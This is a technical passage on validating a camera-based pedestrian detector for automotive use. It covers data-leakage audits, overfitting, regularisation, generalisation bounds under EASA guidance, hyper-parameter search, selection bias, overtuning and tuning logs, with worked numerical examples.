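For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers at a car maker. The machine-learning engineers thought of leakage as a problem with splitting data, while the design and verification engineers thought more about whether the data covered the right scenarios. The engineers tended to notice leakage through odd-looking results more than through dedicated tools. A routine audit would catch more leakage and catch it sooner. If the final test set is hidden from the developers, as AMLAS calls for, the person who keeps it should run the audit and report only the totals.

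1. Check the records. Each image should have a drive, time, position, heading and vehicle attached to it, and no drive should appear in two sets unless the team has deliberately cut it at a boundary.

2. Measure the distance from every validation and test image to the nearest training image. The report should give the share within 5 m and within several larger distances, because a camera sees well past its own position. Lilja and colleagues checked this by removing every nuScenes validation and test sample within 60 m of a training sample from their new split, and MapTRv2's test score hardly moved, from 26.2 to 25.8. Heading matters too, since a camera facing the other way records a different view. The audit should also compare the test set with the validation set. In NAVSIMv1, 80.4% of test scenes lie within 4 m of a validation scene, so anyone who tunes hyper-parameters on the validation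 set is tuning them on the test streets.

3. Search for near-duplicate images. Position records can be wrong, and people copy files. A perceptual hash turns each image into a short string of bits, so that similar pictures get similar strings, and the number of differing bits measures how far apart two pictures are. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) describes an experiment on 6,285 driving images in which the researchers moved test images into the training set step by step and computed this distance for every training–test pair. A team could plant copies in its own data in the same way to find out which distances should raise suspicion. For aerial images, *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2023) reports fewer false matches from perceptual hashes than from a simpler hash based on average brightness. Hashes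 can miss the same street in different light. Comparing features from a neural network is more tolerant, but Babu and colleagues note that it takes more computing power and a carefully chosen threshold.

4. Group the scores by overlap. Suppose 1,500 of the invented team's 2,000 final test sightings lie within 5 m of a training image. The detector missed 75 of those and 57 of the other 500. That makes the same 132 misses as before, or 6.6%, but the miss rate is 5% on familiar streets and 11.4% on new ones. If the car will mostly drive on new streets, 11.4% is the figure to compare with the 7% limit.

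A gap like this can appear without leakage, because the new streets may also be darker or busier. It may also be partly due to chance. Because a detector tends to catch or miss sightings from the same drive together, the team should calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole drives, as Poh and colleagues did. To separate familiarity from difficulty, the team can train a second detector without the drives that pass near the validation streets, replace them with a similar amount of data from elsewhere, and run both detectors on the same validation images. If the second detector misses many more pedestrians on those streets but does equally well on others, training on drives near those streets raised the original score.

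## Checking for overfitting during training

During training, the developers check whether the detector is learning what pedestrians look like or memorising the ones it has seen. They compare its miss rates on the training and validation sets. The difference is an estimate of the generalisation gap, with the validation miss rate used in place of the true error.

### Reading learning curves

A learning curve plots error against the progress of training, usually in epochs. One epoch is one pass through the training set. The invented team might see this:

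| Epoch | Training miss rate | Validation miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 13% |
| 10 | 7% | 8.5% |
| 20 | 3.5% | 5.6% |
| 40 | 1% | 6% |

Both rates fall at first. After epoch 20 the training rate keeps falling while the validation rate rises slightly, which is the usual sign of overfitting. However, the rise is only eight more misses among 2,000 sightings, and a single pedestrian could account for all of them. A team should look for the same pattern in several training runs before treating it as strong evidence of overfitting.

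The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for these curves for both the loss and the error metrics in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which covers learned components in aviation. Validation loss can rise while the miss rate stays flat if the network grows more confident in its existing mistakes but makes no new ones.

The comparison is fair only if the team measures the training and validation rates with the same weights, the same detection threshold and unaltered images. Many training programs report the training rate as a running average over the epoch, measured on deliberately distorted images. This makes the training rate look too high, sometimes higher than the validation rate.

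A second kind of learning curve plots error against the amount of training data. If the validation miss rate falls from 9% to 7.3% to 6% as the team doubles the data twice, more data will probably help again. If the rate only falls from 6.2% to 6.1% to 6%, more data of the same kind probably won't help. The team should add whole drives at each step, not extra frames from drives already in the training set.

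### Three detectors

Suppose the team could end up with any of these:

| Detector | Training miss rate | Validation miss rate | Gap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 6% | 5 points | Overfitting |
| B | 5.5% | 6% | 0.5 points | Underfitting, or a limit in the images and labels |
| C | 1% | 1.5% | 0.5 points | Leakage from a random frame split |

Detectors A and B each miss 120 of the 2,000 validation sightings, or 6%. Taken on their own, these scores are equally good evidence about the 7% limit, even though the gap between training and validation miss rates is ten times as large for one detector as for the other. The requirement limits the miss rate on new cases, which is the training miss rate plus the gap. A small gap is not enough to meet it, because a detector that missed half of all pedestrians in both training and new cases would have no gap.

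The gap helps the developers decide what to do next. Detector A has room to improve on new cases, so they might collect more drives or constrain the fit. Constraining B would probably make it worse. B may be underfitting, meaning it has failed to learn patterns in its training data, in which case a larger network or longer training could help. Or it may already be doing as well as its images and labels allow. To find out, someone should look at the pedestrians B missed in training, using the same shrunken images that the network receives. If a person can find them easily, the network could do better. It probably can't if a pedestrian is only four grey pixels behind a van, or if the label is on a shop mannequin.

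Detector C is the worst of the three detectors, although it has the best validation scores. The team split its frames at random, so the training data included frames from almost every validation scene. In a new city, the detector misses 12% of pedestrians. Following EASA's guidance would not necessarily expose this problem. Under the guidance, the test set should share no data point with the other sets, and a random frame split meets that condition, though applicants may set stricter independence requirements of their own.

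The new city may also be harder, so the team can test C on new streets in the original cities. If C misses 5% there, unfamiliar streets probably account for most of the rise from 1.5% to 5%, and the change of city for most of the rest.

### Ways to reduce or check the gap

Regularisation methods, such as early stopping, weight decay and data augmentation, discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely. Cross-validation, by contrast, only measures overfitting.

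| Method | What it changes | Where validation data come in |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Which saved weights the team keeps | The validation score picks the epoch |
| Weight decay | The loss that training minimises | Only in choosing the strength of the penalty |
| Data augmentation | The training images | Only in choosing which alterations to use |
| k-fold cross-validation | Nothing in the model | Each part of the data serves as validation data once |

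With early stopping, the software saves the weights after every epoch. If the validation score does not improve for a set number of epochs, called the patience, training stops and the software restores the best saved version. On the curve above, that is epoch 20. Because this version was chosen from many for its validation score, the 5.6% is a slightly optimistic estimate.

Weight decay adds a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$ to the training loss, where $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights and $\lambda$ is a hyper-parameter. Each training step becomes

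$$w_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w_t - \eta\,\nabla \mathrm{loss}(f_{w_t}(x_i),\, y_i)$$

so every weight shrinks a little unless the data push it back. With a learning rate of 0.01 and $\lambda = 0.001$, a weight that the data never touch falls to about 37% of its starting value after 100,000 steps. Small weights usually make the output change less abruptly from one image to a similar one. This explanation is weaker for networks that rescale their internal signals, as most image networks do, because there the size of many weights hardly affects the output. EASA suggests that regularisation may be unnecessary when there are far more data than weights, but a camera-based detector with millions of weights is rarely in that position.

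Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of the training images, which may be mirrored, cropped, darkened or overlaid with artificial rain. The label must still be correct after the alteration. For example, an image of a pedestrian can be mirrored, but mirroring a "keep left" sign makes its label wrong. Developers must also split the data before augmenting it, or copies of the same image will end up on both sides of the split. If they add artificial fog, they need to test whether it improves performance in real fog.

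*k*-fold cross-validation extends the city-by-city procedure to any *k* parts of the development data, called folds. Suppose five folds, divided by drive, give miss rates of 5.1%, 5.4%, 5.8%, 6.2% and 9.5%. The average is 6.4%, but the high rate in the fifth fold deserves more attention. That fold might hold most of the night drives. A single validation set could have left out those drives or contained only those drives.

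The result of five-fold cross-validation describes the training recipe, since none of the five models goes into the car. The spread between folds is an unreliable margin of error, because any two of the models share most of their training data. EASA lists *k*-fold sampling among the ways to estimate how much a model depends on its particular training set. If the team also uses the folds to choose $\lambda$, the average overstates performance, and the team needs nested cross-validation, which adds an outer layer of folds.

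### Why a perfect training score need not be a fault

By traditional advice, detector A's 1% training miss rate would have been suspicious in itself. That advice assumes a trade-off between bias, the error from a model too simple to fit the pattern, and variance, the error from a model so flexible that a different training sample would have produced a quite different model. As models grow, bias falls and variance rises, so the error on new cases should fall and then rise. EASA's guidance still follows this view and recommends a family of models complex enough to keep bias low but not so complex that variance becomes high.

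The CIFAR-10 network fitted all its training labels and still did well on new pictures, which is hard to reconcile with a U-shaped curve. A model that fits all its training labels is said to interpolate them. Theory about interpolation existed long before deep learning. Hardt and Recht describe an early theorem about how the Perceptron, a simple image classifier that Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957, generalises when it has fitted its training data.

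A model with one layer of weights shows how this can work. Let the output be a weighted sum of *p* features, and let there be *n* training examples. With fewer weights than examples, the model usually cannot fit them all. When *p* equals *n*, typically exactly one set of weights fits. It has to reproduce every labelling error, often with huge weights that cancel out on the training examples and nowhere else. With more weights than examples, infinitely many sets fit perfectly, and training decides among them. If training minimises squared error by small steps from zero, it arrives at

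$$\hat{w} = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y$$

where *X* is the table of features, with one row per example, and *y* holds the labels. Of all the perfect fits, this one has the smallest sum of squared weights. The extra features let the model absorb the labelling errors with many small adjustments, which often do little harm to its output on new cases.

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling Modern Machine-Learning Practice and the Classical Bias–Variance Trade-Off*, called the resulting curve double descent. As the model grows, the error on new cases falls, rises to a peak near the size at which the model can just fit its training data, and then falls again. The classical U-shaped curve is the left-hand part of this one. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found the pattern in modern networks, most clearly when some labels were wrong. They also found it over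 the course of training, so early stopping with a short patience can end training after the first dip in error and miss a later, lower one. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) gives a proof for certain linear models, and experimental evidence for networks, that well-tuned weight decay can remove the peak.

Why training tends to find fits that generalise is less well understood for deep networks than for linear models. For an assessor, a training miss rate near zero is neither good nor bad in itself, but it makes accurate labels more important, because a network that fits everything also fits the annotators' mistakes. A validation set labelled by the same people may not reveal those mistakes.

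### What a generalisation bound guarantees

A validation score estimates the gap for one model. A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how large the gap is likely to be, and some bounds need only the training data. The classic kind goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971. EASA gives a version that, with *N* training examples, reads

$$|R(f) - R_S(f)| < \sqrt{\frac{d_{VC}\,\log(2N/d_{VC}) + \log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

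Here $R(f)$ is the true error and $R_S(f)$ is the training error. The bound may fail with probability $\delta$, say 5%, over the random draw of the training set. The VC dimension, $d_{VC}$, measures the flexibility of the family of models that training could have produced. It is the largest number of inputs for which the family can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. The bound is tighter when there is more data or the family is less flexible. Textbook versions include extra constants that make it somewhat looser.

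For ordinary deep networks, the VC dimension is at least of the order of the number of weights. A family that can fit any labels on its whole training set has a $d_{VC}$ of at least *N*, the size of that set. Setting $d_{VC}$ equal to *N* gives a gap of up to 83 percentage points, which is useless for a 7% requirement, and the formula no longer applies when $d_{VC}$ is larger. Even a small network with a $d_{VC}$ of one million would need 100 million labelled sightings to reduce the limit to 23 points, and about 124 billion to reduce it to one.

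A bound from held-out data is far simpler. If the model is fixed before it meets *n* independent test cases, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$R(f) \le R_S(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where *S* is now the test set. Nothing in the formula depends on the size of the network. For 2,000 sightings and $\delta$ = 5%, the margin is 2.7 points, so a test miss rate of 6.6% gives a limit of 9.3%. That is looser than the 7.6% from the confidence interval in the earlier example, because this margin has to hold for any miss rate, including 50%. A margin of one point needs about 15,000 independent sightings, against 124 billion for the small network above. Sightings from the same drive are not independent, so the real number would be higher.

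The two bounds differ because the VC bound holds for every model in the family at once, including those that memorise the training data, while the test-set bound covers a single finished model.

Newer bounds are tighter because they depend on the model that training found. In the PAC-Bayes approach, the analyst fixes a probability distribution over weights in advance, and the bound grows as training moves further from it. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks with Many More Parameters than Training Data* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) reports an error limit of about 16% on a two-class version of a handwritten-digit task, for networks that draw their weights partly at random and had a test error of about 3%. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues obtained a limit of about 58%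 on CIFAR-10, and about 17% when they used some of the training data to choose the starting distribution, which makes the remaining training data work rather like a test set. By comparison, a network that got 11% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures wrong would have a limit of 12.2% from the test set alone, provided nobody had used those pictures during development.

Guaranteeing that a deep learning model will generalise remains an open problem. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain describe generalisation bounds for deep learning as "typically vacuous, not computable or restricted to specific model classes" in a 2026 paper listed in ServiceNow AI Research's *Generalization Guarantees*.

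### EASA's demand for bounds

EASA has no authority over cars, but objective LM-04 of its guidance says the applicant "should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds", which the road-vehicle texts do not ask for. Under LM-14, the applicant then checks those bounds against the test data. The guidance is Issue 02 of a concept paper, published in March 2024, and is not law. Proposed Issue 03 is dated 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026), and EASA invited comments on it until 12 August. The agency is also proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act.

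EASA concedes that for large models such as neural networks, the generalisation bounds are often too large to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data. For now, it points applicants to bounds obtained during testing, which do not depend on the model's complexity but require a large test set. It also funded a research project, MLEAP, and lists "generalisation guarantee" among the project's three main subjects.

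*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Proposed Issue 03 splits LM-04 into one objective to meet before testing and another afterwards. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues expect large networks to fail the first because the theoretical bounds are still too loose.

There is still a decent case for asking applicants to state a generalisation bound before testing. The bound is then a prediction that the test can refute, and stating $\delta$ makes the remaining doubt explicit. The requirement also gives developers a reason to choose a smaller model when one is good enough, and the bound would help them decide how much data to collect.

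The argument against the first objective is that a team can meet it only with a bound too loose to be useful, or by choosing a model too small for the task. Guaranteeing that a camera-based detector has a miss rate of at most 84% does not make it safer. A more serious objection is that neither kind of bound covers conditions that the source never sampled, even though EASA calls the quantity on one side of the gap the "expected operational error". For a pedestrian detector, it is therefore reasonable to require a test-set bound with a stated $\delta$, but not currently a bound based on model complexity.

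For some small problems, a team can avoid estimating the gap by checking every input. Christensen and colleagues trained networks to reproduce the tables of two simplified systems that advise pilots how to avoid a collision. They ran the networks on every input in the tables and stored the correct answer wherever a network got it wrong. The networks were right on 99.65% of inputs for horizontal manoeuvres and 97.77% for vertical ones. With the stored corrections, the combined systems are guaranteed to match the tables at every listed input, and the software rounds any value in between to the nearest one. One part of the vertical system has about four million inputs, but there are far too many possible camera images to list, and there is no table of correct answers to check them against.

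## Choosing hyper-parameters and allowing for the choice

Early stopping and weight decay have their own hyper-parameters, which the team has to choose along with the others. The team usually trains many versions of the detector and keeps the one with the best validation score. This is a good way to find a detector, but its validation score is too optimistic, by an amount that depends on how the team searched.

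### Four ways to search

A setting assigns a value to every hyper-parameter. To score a setting, the team trains a detector with it and counts the misses on the validation set. The search methods differ mainly in how they pick the settings to try.

In grid search, the team lists a few values for each hyper-parameter and tries every combination. With five values each, three hyper-parameters require 125 training runs and six require 15,625. *Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021), a review of the field, recommends grid search for no more than two or three hyper-parameters.

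In random search, the team gives each hyper-parameter a range and draws values from it at random. This usually works better than a grid search when there are many hyper-parameters, because often only a few matter. Suppose the learning rate matters and a second hyper-parameter doesn't. A three-by-three grid tests only three learning rates in nine runs, while random search tests nine. Random search is also easy to extend, since the team can draw more settings.

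Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to choose the next setting:

1. Train and score a few settings, usually random ones.
2. Fit a surrogate, a cheap statistical model that predicts the validation miss rate of any untried setting and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. Pick the setting that looks most worth trying, train it and score it.
4. Add the result to the record, refit the surrogate and repeat until the budget runs out.

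A common rule for the third step is to pick the setting with the largest expected improvement,

$$\mathrm{EI} = \mathbb{E}\big(\max(c_{\min} - C,\ 0)\big)$$

where $c_{\min}$ is the best miss rate so far and $C$ is the surrogate's uncertain prediction for the new setting. Suppose the best rate so far is 6%. The surrogate predicts 5.9% for one setting, give or take 0.1 points, and 6.3% for another, give or take 0.8. The expected improvements are about 0.11 and 0.19 points, so the search tries the setting with the worse prediction, because it has more chance of a large gain.

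Early-terminating search saves computing time by dropping weak settings before they are fully trained. In successive halving, the team trains many settings briefly, keeps the best fraction, trains those for longer and repeats. A worked schedule in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) starts with 27 settings at 8 epochs, keeps 9 for 24 epochs and 3 for 72, and then picks the best. That takes 648 epochs, against 1,944 for training all 27 for 72 epochs. However, a setting that learns slowly at first, perhaps because of a low learning rate, can be dropped before it overtakes the others. Hyperband reduces this risk by running several schedules, some with many settings and short first rounds, others with fewer settings and longer ones. The experiments in *Hyperband* (2016) included random search with twice the budget as a baseline. This is a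 sensible comparison for any team, since an elaborate method that can't beat it is probably not worth using.

### What to fix before the search

The team should write down four things before the first run: the search space, the budget, the metric and the seeds.

The search space is the list of hyper-parameters with their ranges. A range that is too narrow may contain no good setting, and one that is too wide wastes runs. The scale also affects which values the search tries. If a team draws learning rates evenly between 0.0001 and 0.1, about 90% of the draws will be above 0.01. If it draws them evenly on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold interval gets about a third of the draws.

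*Hyperparameter Optimization* mentions a rule of thumb that sets the budget at 50 or 100 settings per hyper-parameter. Four hyper-parameters would then need 200 to 400 training runs, which may be more than a team with a large image network can complete. The team should fix the budget before the search starts, whatever its size. A team that keeps searching until some setting scores below 7% will probably find one, even if no setting meets the requirement.

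The metric should reflect how much harm different mistakes cause on the road. A hyper-parameter search, unlike training, can use any score the team can compute, such as a miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate or the worse of the day and night rates. A team that tunes on plain accuracy loses this advantage.

A seed is the number that starts the random number generator. It determines the initial weights and the order of the training images, so two runs with the same setting but different seeds give different detectors. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) cites an earlier sweep of up to 10,000 seeds on image benchmarks, in which the typical spread was small but a few seeds did much better or worse than the rest. A team could train each setting with the same three seeds, compare the averages, and decide in advance which seed's detector it will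 use. If it keeps the best seed instead, each seed counts as another attempt.

### The detection threshold

Because changing the detection threshold requires no retraining, a team can easily adjust it late in a project, even though it directly affects how many pedestrians the car misses. The invented detector might give these validation results:

| Threshold | Pedestrians missed | Pedestrian-free frames with a false alarm |
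|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 9% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 4% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 5% |

If the team borrows the limit of 1% of frames from the stop-sign example, only the threshold of 0.5 meets both requirements. A threshold of 0.3 would detect a third of the pedestrians missed at 0.5, but it would also cause more false alarms, which can make the car brake unnecessarily, and the driver behind may not stop in time. Suppose the car brakes after three false alarms in a row, the camera takes ten frames per second, and errors in different frames are independent. On an empty road, the car would brake falsely about once in 130 hours at a threshold of 0.5 and about once in 8 hours at 0.3. In practice, false alarms tend to persist because the same statue stays in view, so the car would brake falsely more often than this.

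Safety engineers have to decide, from the likely harm, how many episodes of false braking are acceptable for each pedestrian the detector would otherwise miss, and the decision belongs in the requirements. A search algorithm cannot make this decision, and the default decision threshold of 0.5 in much software is only a convention.

Candidates should also be compared at comparable thresholds. One network may generally give higher confidence scores than another, so a shared threshold of 0.5 could make it look better at finding pedestrians only because it raises more alarms. *Hyperparameter Optimization* suggests finding the best threshold for each setting separately before comparing the settings. For the pedestrian detector, this could mean choosing each candidate's threshold to give false alarms in 0.6% of frames, then comparing miss rates.

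Raising the detector's threshold until it misses exactly 140 of the 2,000 validation sightings, the 7% limit, gives as few false alarms as the limit allows, but the true miss rate is then about as likely to be above 7% as below it. Aiming for 120 misses leaves a margin of nearly two standard errors. The team also needs to choose a new threshold whenever the weights change, including when engineers compress the network for the car's computer.

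### Selection bias

Suppose the team tries fifty settings, and by bad luck none of the hyper-parameters makes any difference. All fifty detectors have a true miss rate of 6%. Their validation scores will still differ, because each is a count over a finite sample. For 2,000 independent sightings, the standard error of one score is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{2000}} \approx 0.0053$$

or 0.53 percentage points. Some detectors will score above 6% and others below, and the team picks the lowest. If the errors in the fifty scores are independent and roughly normal, the lowest lies on average about 2.25 standard errors below the true rate:

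$$6\% - 2.25 \times 0.53 \approx 4.8\%$$

The team's detector appears to miss 4.8% of pedestrians but actually misses 6%. Each score on its own was an unbiased estimate, so the 1.2-point bias comes entirely from picking the best score.

In practice the errors are correlated, because all fifty detectors face the same sightings. We can write the score of setting *i* as

$$s_i = 6\% + \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z_0 + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_i\right)$$

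where $Z_0$ is luck that all the settings share, such as a validation set with many easy pedestrians, $Z_i$ is luck particular to setting *i*, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two settings. Choosing among the settings can exploit only the second kind. The average bias therefore shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.8 this is 0.45, and the best detector appears to score about 5.5%.

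| Settings tried | Best score, independent errors | Best score, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| 50 | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| 500 | 4.4% | 5.3% |

The bias from picking the best setting grows slowly with the number of settings tried, so going from 50 to 500 adds much less than going from 1 to 50. Chance differences in the validation set also affect every detector's score. They would average out over many validation sets, but the team has only one, and an easy set would make every detector look good.

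The amount of data matters more. Ten times as many independent sightings would cut the bias for fifty independent settings from 1.2 points to about 0.4. But sightings from the same drive resemble each other, which increases the bias. If 2,000 sightings carry only as much information as 500 independent ones, the standard error and the bias both double.

In a real search, some settings are better than others, so tuning is worth doing. Suppose the true miss rates of the fifty settings vary around 6% with a standard deviation of 0.53 percentage points, the same as the sampling error. If the errors are independent, the winning setting has a measured miss rate of about 4.3% on average and a true rate of about 5.2%. The search has found a better detector, but its measured miss rate is still almost a point too low.

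The number of settings also understates the number of attempts. *GeNeX* (2026) counts every checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) scored on the validation data as an attempt. If the invented team trains each of its fifty settings for 40 epochs and lets early stopping pick the best epoch, it has chosen among 2,000 scores. Checkpoints from the same run are very similar, so the bias is smaller than for 2,000 separate settings but larger than for fifty.

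### Nested cross-validation and the untouched test

*Hyperparameter Optimization* illustrates the remedy with a model that guesses at random between two equally common classes. Its true error is 50%, and its one hyper-parameter does nothing. Tuning it still produces a best score below 50%, and the score gets better with more attempts and with less data. Nested cross-validation puts the estimate back at about 50%, because it scores each winner on data that the search never used. With five outer folds, divided by drive, the invented team would proceed as follows:

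1. Set one fold aside.
2. Run the whole search on the other four folds, scoring each of the fifty settings by an inner three-fold cross-validation.
3. Train the winning setting on all four folds and measure its miss rate on the fold set aside.
4. Repeat for each of the other outer folds and average the five miss rates.

Anything the team chooses from data, including the threshold, belongs inside the second step. The search takes 5 × 3 × 50 = 750 training runs by the formula in *RobustModelMaker* (2026), and training the winners takes five more. The five searches may well pick five different learning rates, which is fine because the average estimates how well the whole recipe works, including the search. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) quotes Varma and Simon, who tested the method in 2006, as calling this average an "almost unbiased estimate"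 of the true error. The team then runs the search once more on all its development data to get the detector it will use.

*Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018) argues that the extra computation is usually not justified for choosing between classifiers. An optimistic score does little harm to the choice if it is about equally optimistic for every candidate. But the paper also accepts that ordinary cross-validation gives a biased estimate of performance once the team has tuned on it, and a safety case depends on that estimate as well as on the choice of classifier.

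For a camera-based detector, a final test on unused data is usually a better remedy than nested cross-validation. The team finishes the search, freezes the detector and its threshold, and measures the miss rate on 2,000 new sightings. The expected score is the true 6%, however many settings the team tried, provided it uses the final test set only once. This also measures the detector that will go into the car, which nested cross-validation never tests. Nested cross-validation is mainly useful with small data sets. According to *RobustModelMaker*, the inflation from tuning is worst with samples in the low hundreds. A team with thousands of sightings from only 60 drives may be closer to that situation than the number of sightings suggests.

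### When tuning picks a worse model

Selection bias makes the winner's score too good. Tuning can also go wrong by replacing a good setting with a worse one that got lucky. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call this overtuning and define it by following the search as it runs. At any time, the incumbent is the setting with the best validation score so far. Overtuning is the true error of the current incumbent minus the lowest true error of any incumbent up to that point:

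$$\mathrm{ot}_t = R(\lambda_t^*) - \min_{t' \le t} R(\lambda_{t'}^*)$$

Here $\lambda_t^*$ is the incumbent after *t* settings and *R* is its true error, which Schneider and colleagues estimate in practice on a separate test set. Suppose the invented team starts from a default setting with a true miss rate of 7.1%. The next incumbent has a true rate of 6.1%. A third setting then replaces it because its validation score is better, but its true rate is 6.5%, so overtuning is 0.4 percentage points. Schneider and colleagues divide this by the largest true improvement over the first setting, here one point, to get a relative overtuning of 0.4. They call overtuning severe when this value is above 1, which means the search ended with a worse model than it started with.

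In the example with fifty equally good settings, overtuning is zero because no choice among them could do any harm. The best score is still 1.2 points too low, so the score from a search can be inaccurate even when the search picks the right setting.

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of search results, several of them on tabular data, that included a validation and a test score for every setting. They found no overtuning in about 60% of searches, relative overtuning below 0.1 in 70%, and severe overtuning in about 10%. One collection showed almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the searches had some overtuning and more than 15% had severe overtuning.

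These shares appear to leave out the roughly 38.5% of searches in which the true score improved by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving them out makes sense because the ratio is unstable or undefined there. But the excluded group includes every search whose first setting was the best incumbent, where further tuning could only do harm. The share of all searches that made the model worse could therefore be higher or lower than 10%.

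To see what helps, they analysed 14,400 random searches from one of the collections, each with 500 settings. The searches used ten data sets, with samples of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 examples.

| Remedy | Effect in the reanalysis |
|---|---|
| 5,000 examples instead of 500 | Odds of any overtuning about 47% lower |
| Five rounds of five-fold cross-validation instead of one validation set | Odds about 38% lower |
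| Bayesian optimisation instead of random search | Odds slightly higher, but overtuning about a quarter smaller where it occurred |
| Stopping a Bayesian search early | Slightly smaller overtuning |
| New validation split for each setting | Slightly worse overall, but better with a single validation set and one particular metric |

The last three rows come from related comparisons on the same collection, and the Bayesian ones tried at most 250 settings. Longer searches made overtuning more likely, but the increase slowed as the searches grew. Schneider and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and none of the percentages should carry over directly to a pedestrian detector. The advice to use more validation data and repeated cross-validation is still sound, since both reduce the effect of chance on each score.

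A remedy for overtuning can leave the winning score just as misleading. In the one case where new splits clearly helped, the searches found better settings, but the gap between validation and test scores grew, so the team would have had a better detector and a more optimistic estimate of its performance. Avoiding overtuning also matters less than finding a good detector. A team that tries only one setting can't overtune, but it will usually end up with a worse detector than a team that tries fifty and overtunes a little.

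### The Delft study

Textbooks forbid tuning on the test set. Fregonara and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, measured how much damage it does. They used two image-style benchmarks and three text tasks, with eight models for each. One run consisted of these steps:

1. Draw a new training set and divide the leftover examples at random into two halves, one for validation and one for testing.
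2. Draw 30 random settings, with the seed as one of the hyper-parameters, and train a model with each.
3. Pick the model with the best validation accuracy and the model with the best test accuracy.
4. Subtract the test accuracy of the first from that of the second.

They repeated this 30 times for each of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark, training 36,000 models in total. The difference in the last step can't be negative, and it is zero when both rules pick the same model.

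| Benchmark | Test examples per run | Runs with no gap | Mean gap, range over eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (pictures) | about 11,040 | 48% | 0.08 to 0.18 points |
| CoLA (grammar) | about 1,763 | 20% | 0.20 to 0.85 points |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | about 750 | 13% | 0.99 to 1.58 points |
| MNIST-1D (simple signals) | about 736 | 41% | 0.72 to 1.56 points |
| RTE (textual inference) | about 509 | 26% | 1.26 to 2.81 points |

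In nearly all the runs without a gap, validation and test tuning had picked the same setting. Fregonara and colleagues also compared each mean gap with the standard deviation of the validation-tuned model's test accuracy over the 30 runs. The gap was smaller in 20 of the 24 cases in their main results, and in 15 of 16 further cases from CoLA and RTE. The eight models ranked in the same order under both tuning methods on three benchmarks, and on the other two, one pair of neighbours with almost equal scores changed places. They conclude that test tuning is fairly benign when everyone does it, and that researchers should report it openly.

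For a leaderboard this is a reasonable conclusion, and openness is better than a rule that people quietly break. But a safety case has to show that the detector's miss rate is below 7%, and knowing that it beats seven other detectors doesn't help with that. On MRPC, the best model had an error rate of 13.8% after validation tuning and appeared to have one of 12.8% after test tuning. All eight models improved by a similar amount, so their order barely changed. If the limit had been 13%, tuning on the test set would have made a failing model appear to pass.

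Comparing selection bias with run-to-run variation is also the wrong way to judge how much the bias matters for safety. Selection bias always makes the model look better, and an ordinary confidence interval allows only for random variation, which makes some scores too high and others too low. A detector with a true miss rate of 7.5% and a bias of one percentage point would show a miss rate of 6.5% on average, even if the spread between runs were much larger than the bias.

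The gaps on CIFAR-10 are small enough to ignore for many purposes, but they come from about 11,000 test pictures. Since the validation and test sets are random halves of the same pool, models chosen on either half should be equally good on average, so the mean gap is a direct estimate of selection bias. For 30 independent settings with an error of 6%, the formula above gives a bias of about 0.46 points. The actual gaps were less than half that, which suggests that the settings' errors were strongly correlated or that only a few settings were close to the best. With 2,000 sightings instead of 11,000 pictures, the same reasoning gives a bias more than twice as large. The smaller benchmarks in the table had gaps of up to 2.8 points.

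Fregonara and colleagues point out that they tested only random search, mostly with 30 settings. Bayesian optimisation and manual tuning, which use earlier results to choose new settings, might produce larger gaps. When the researchers tried 100 settings on one MNIST-1D model with larger data sets, the two rules still agreed in 53% of runs.

Another limit, more important for driving, is that the study's splits are random halves of one pool. Both halves contain the same kinds of cases, so a setting that does well on one will tend to do well on the other. The study therefore can't show whether hyper-parameters tuned in dry Boston will suit a rainy city. That requires tests on conditions withheld from training.

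### What a tuning log can show

A tuning log should begin with the dated plan for the search, followed by an entry for every run, including those that crashed or were abandoned. Each entry should give the setting, seed, data version, code version and every validation score that influenced a choice. Search software already keeps most of this, because Bayesian optimisation can't work without a record of earlier results. Gaps tend to arise when people try something by hand and forget to write it down.

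Automated research makes it harder to count trials. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) analyses 10,000 machine-learning experiments that agents built on large language models proposed and ran themselves. Such an agent can rewrite the network's code as well as adjust numbers within a fixed range. A log of learning rates alone would miss most of what it tried, so the log also has to record each code change.

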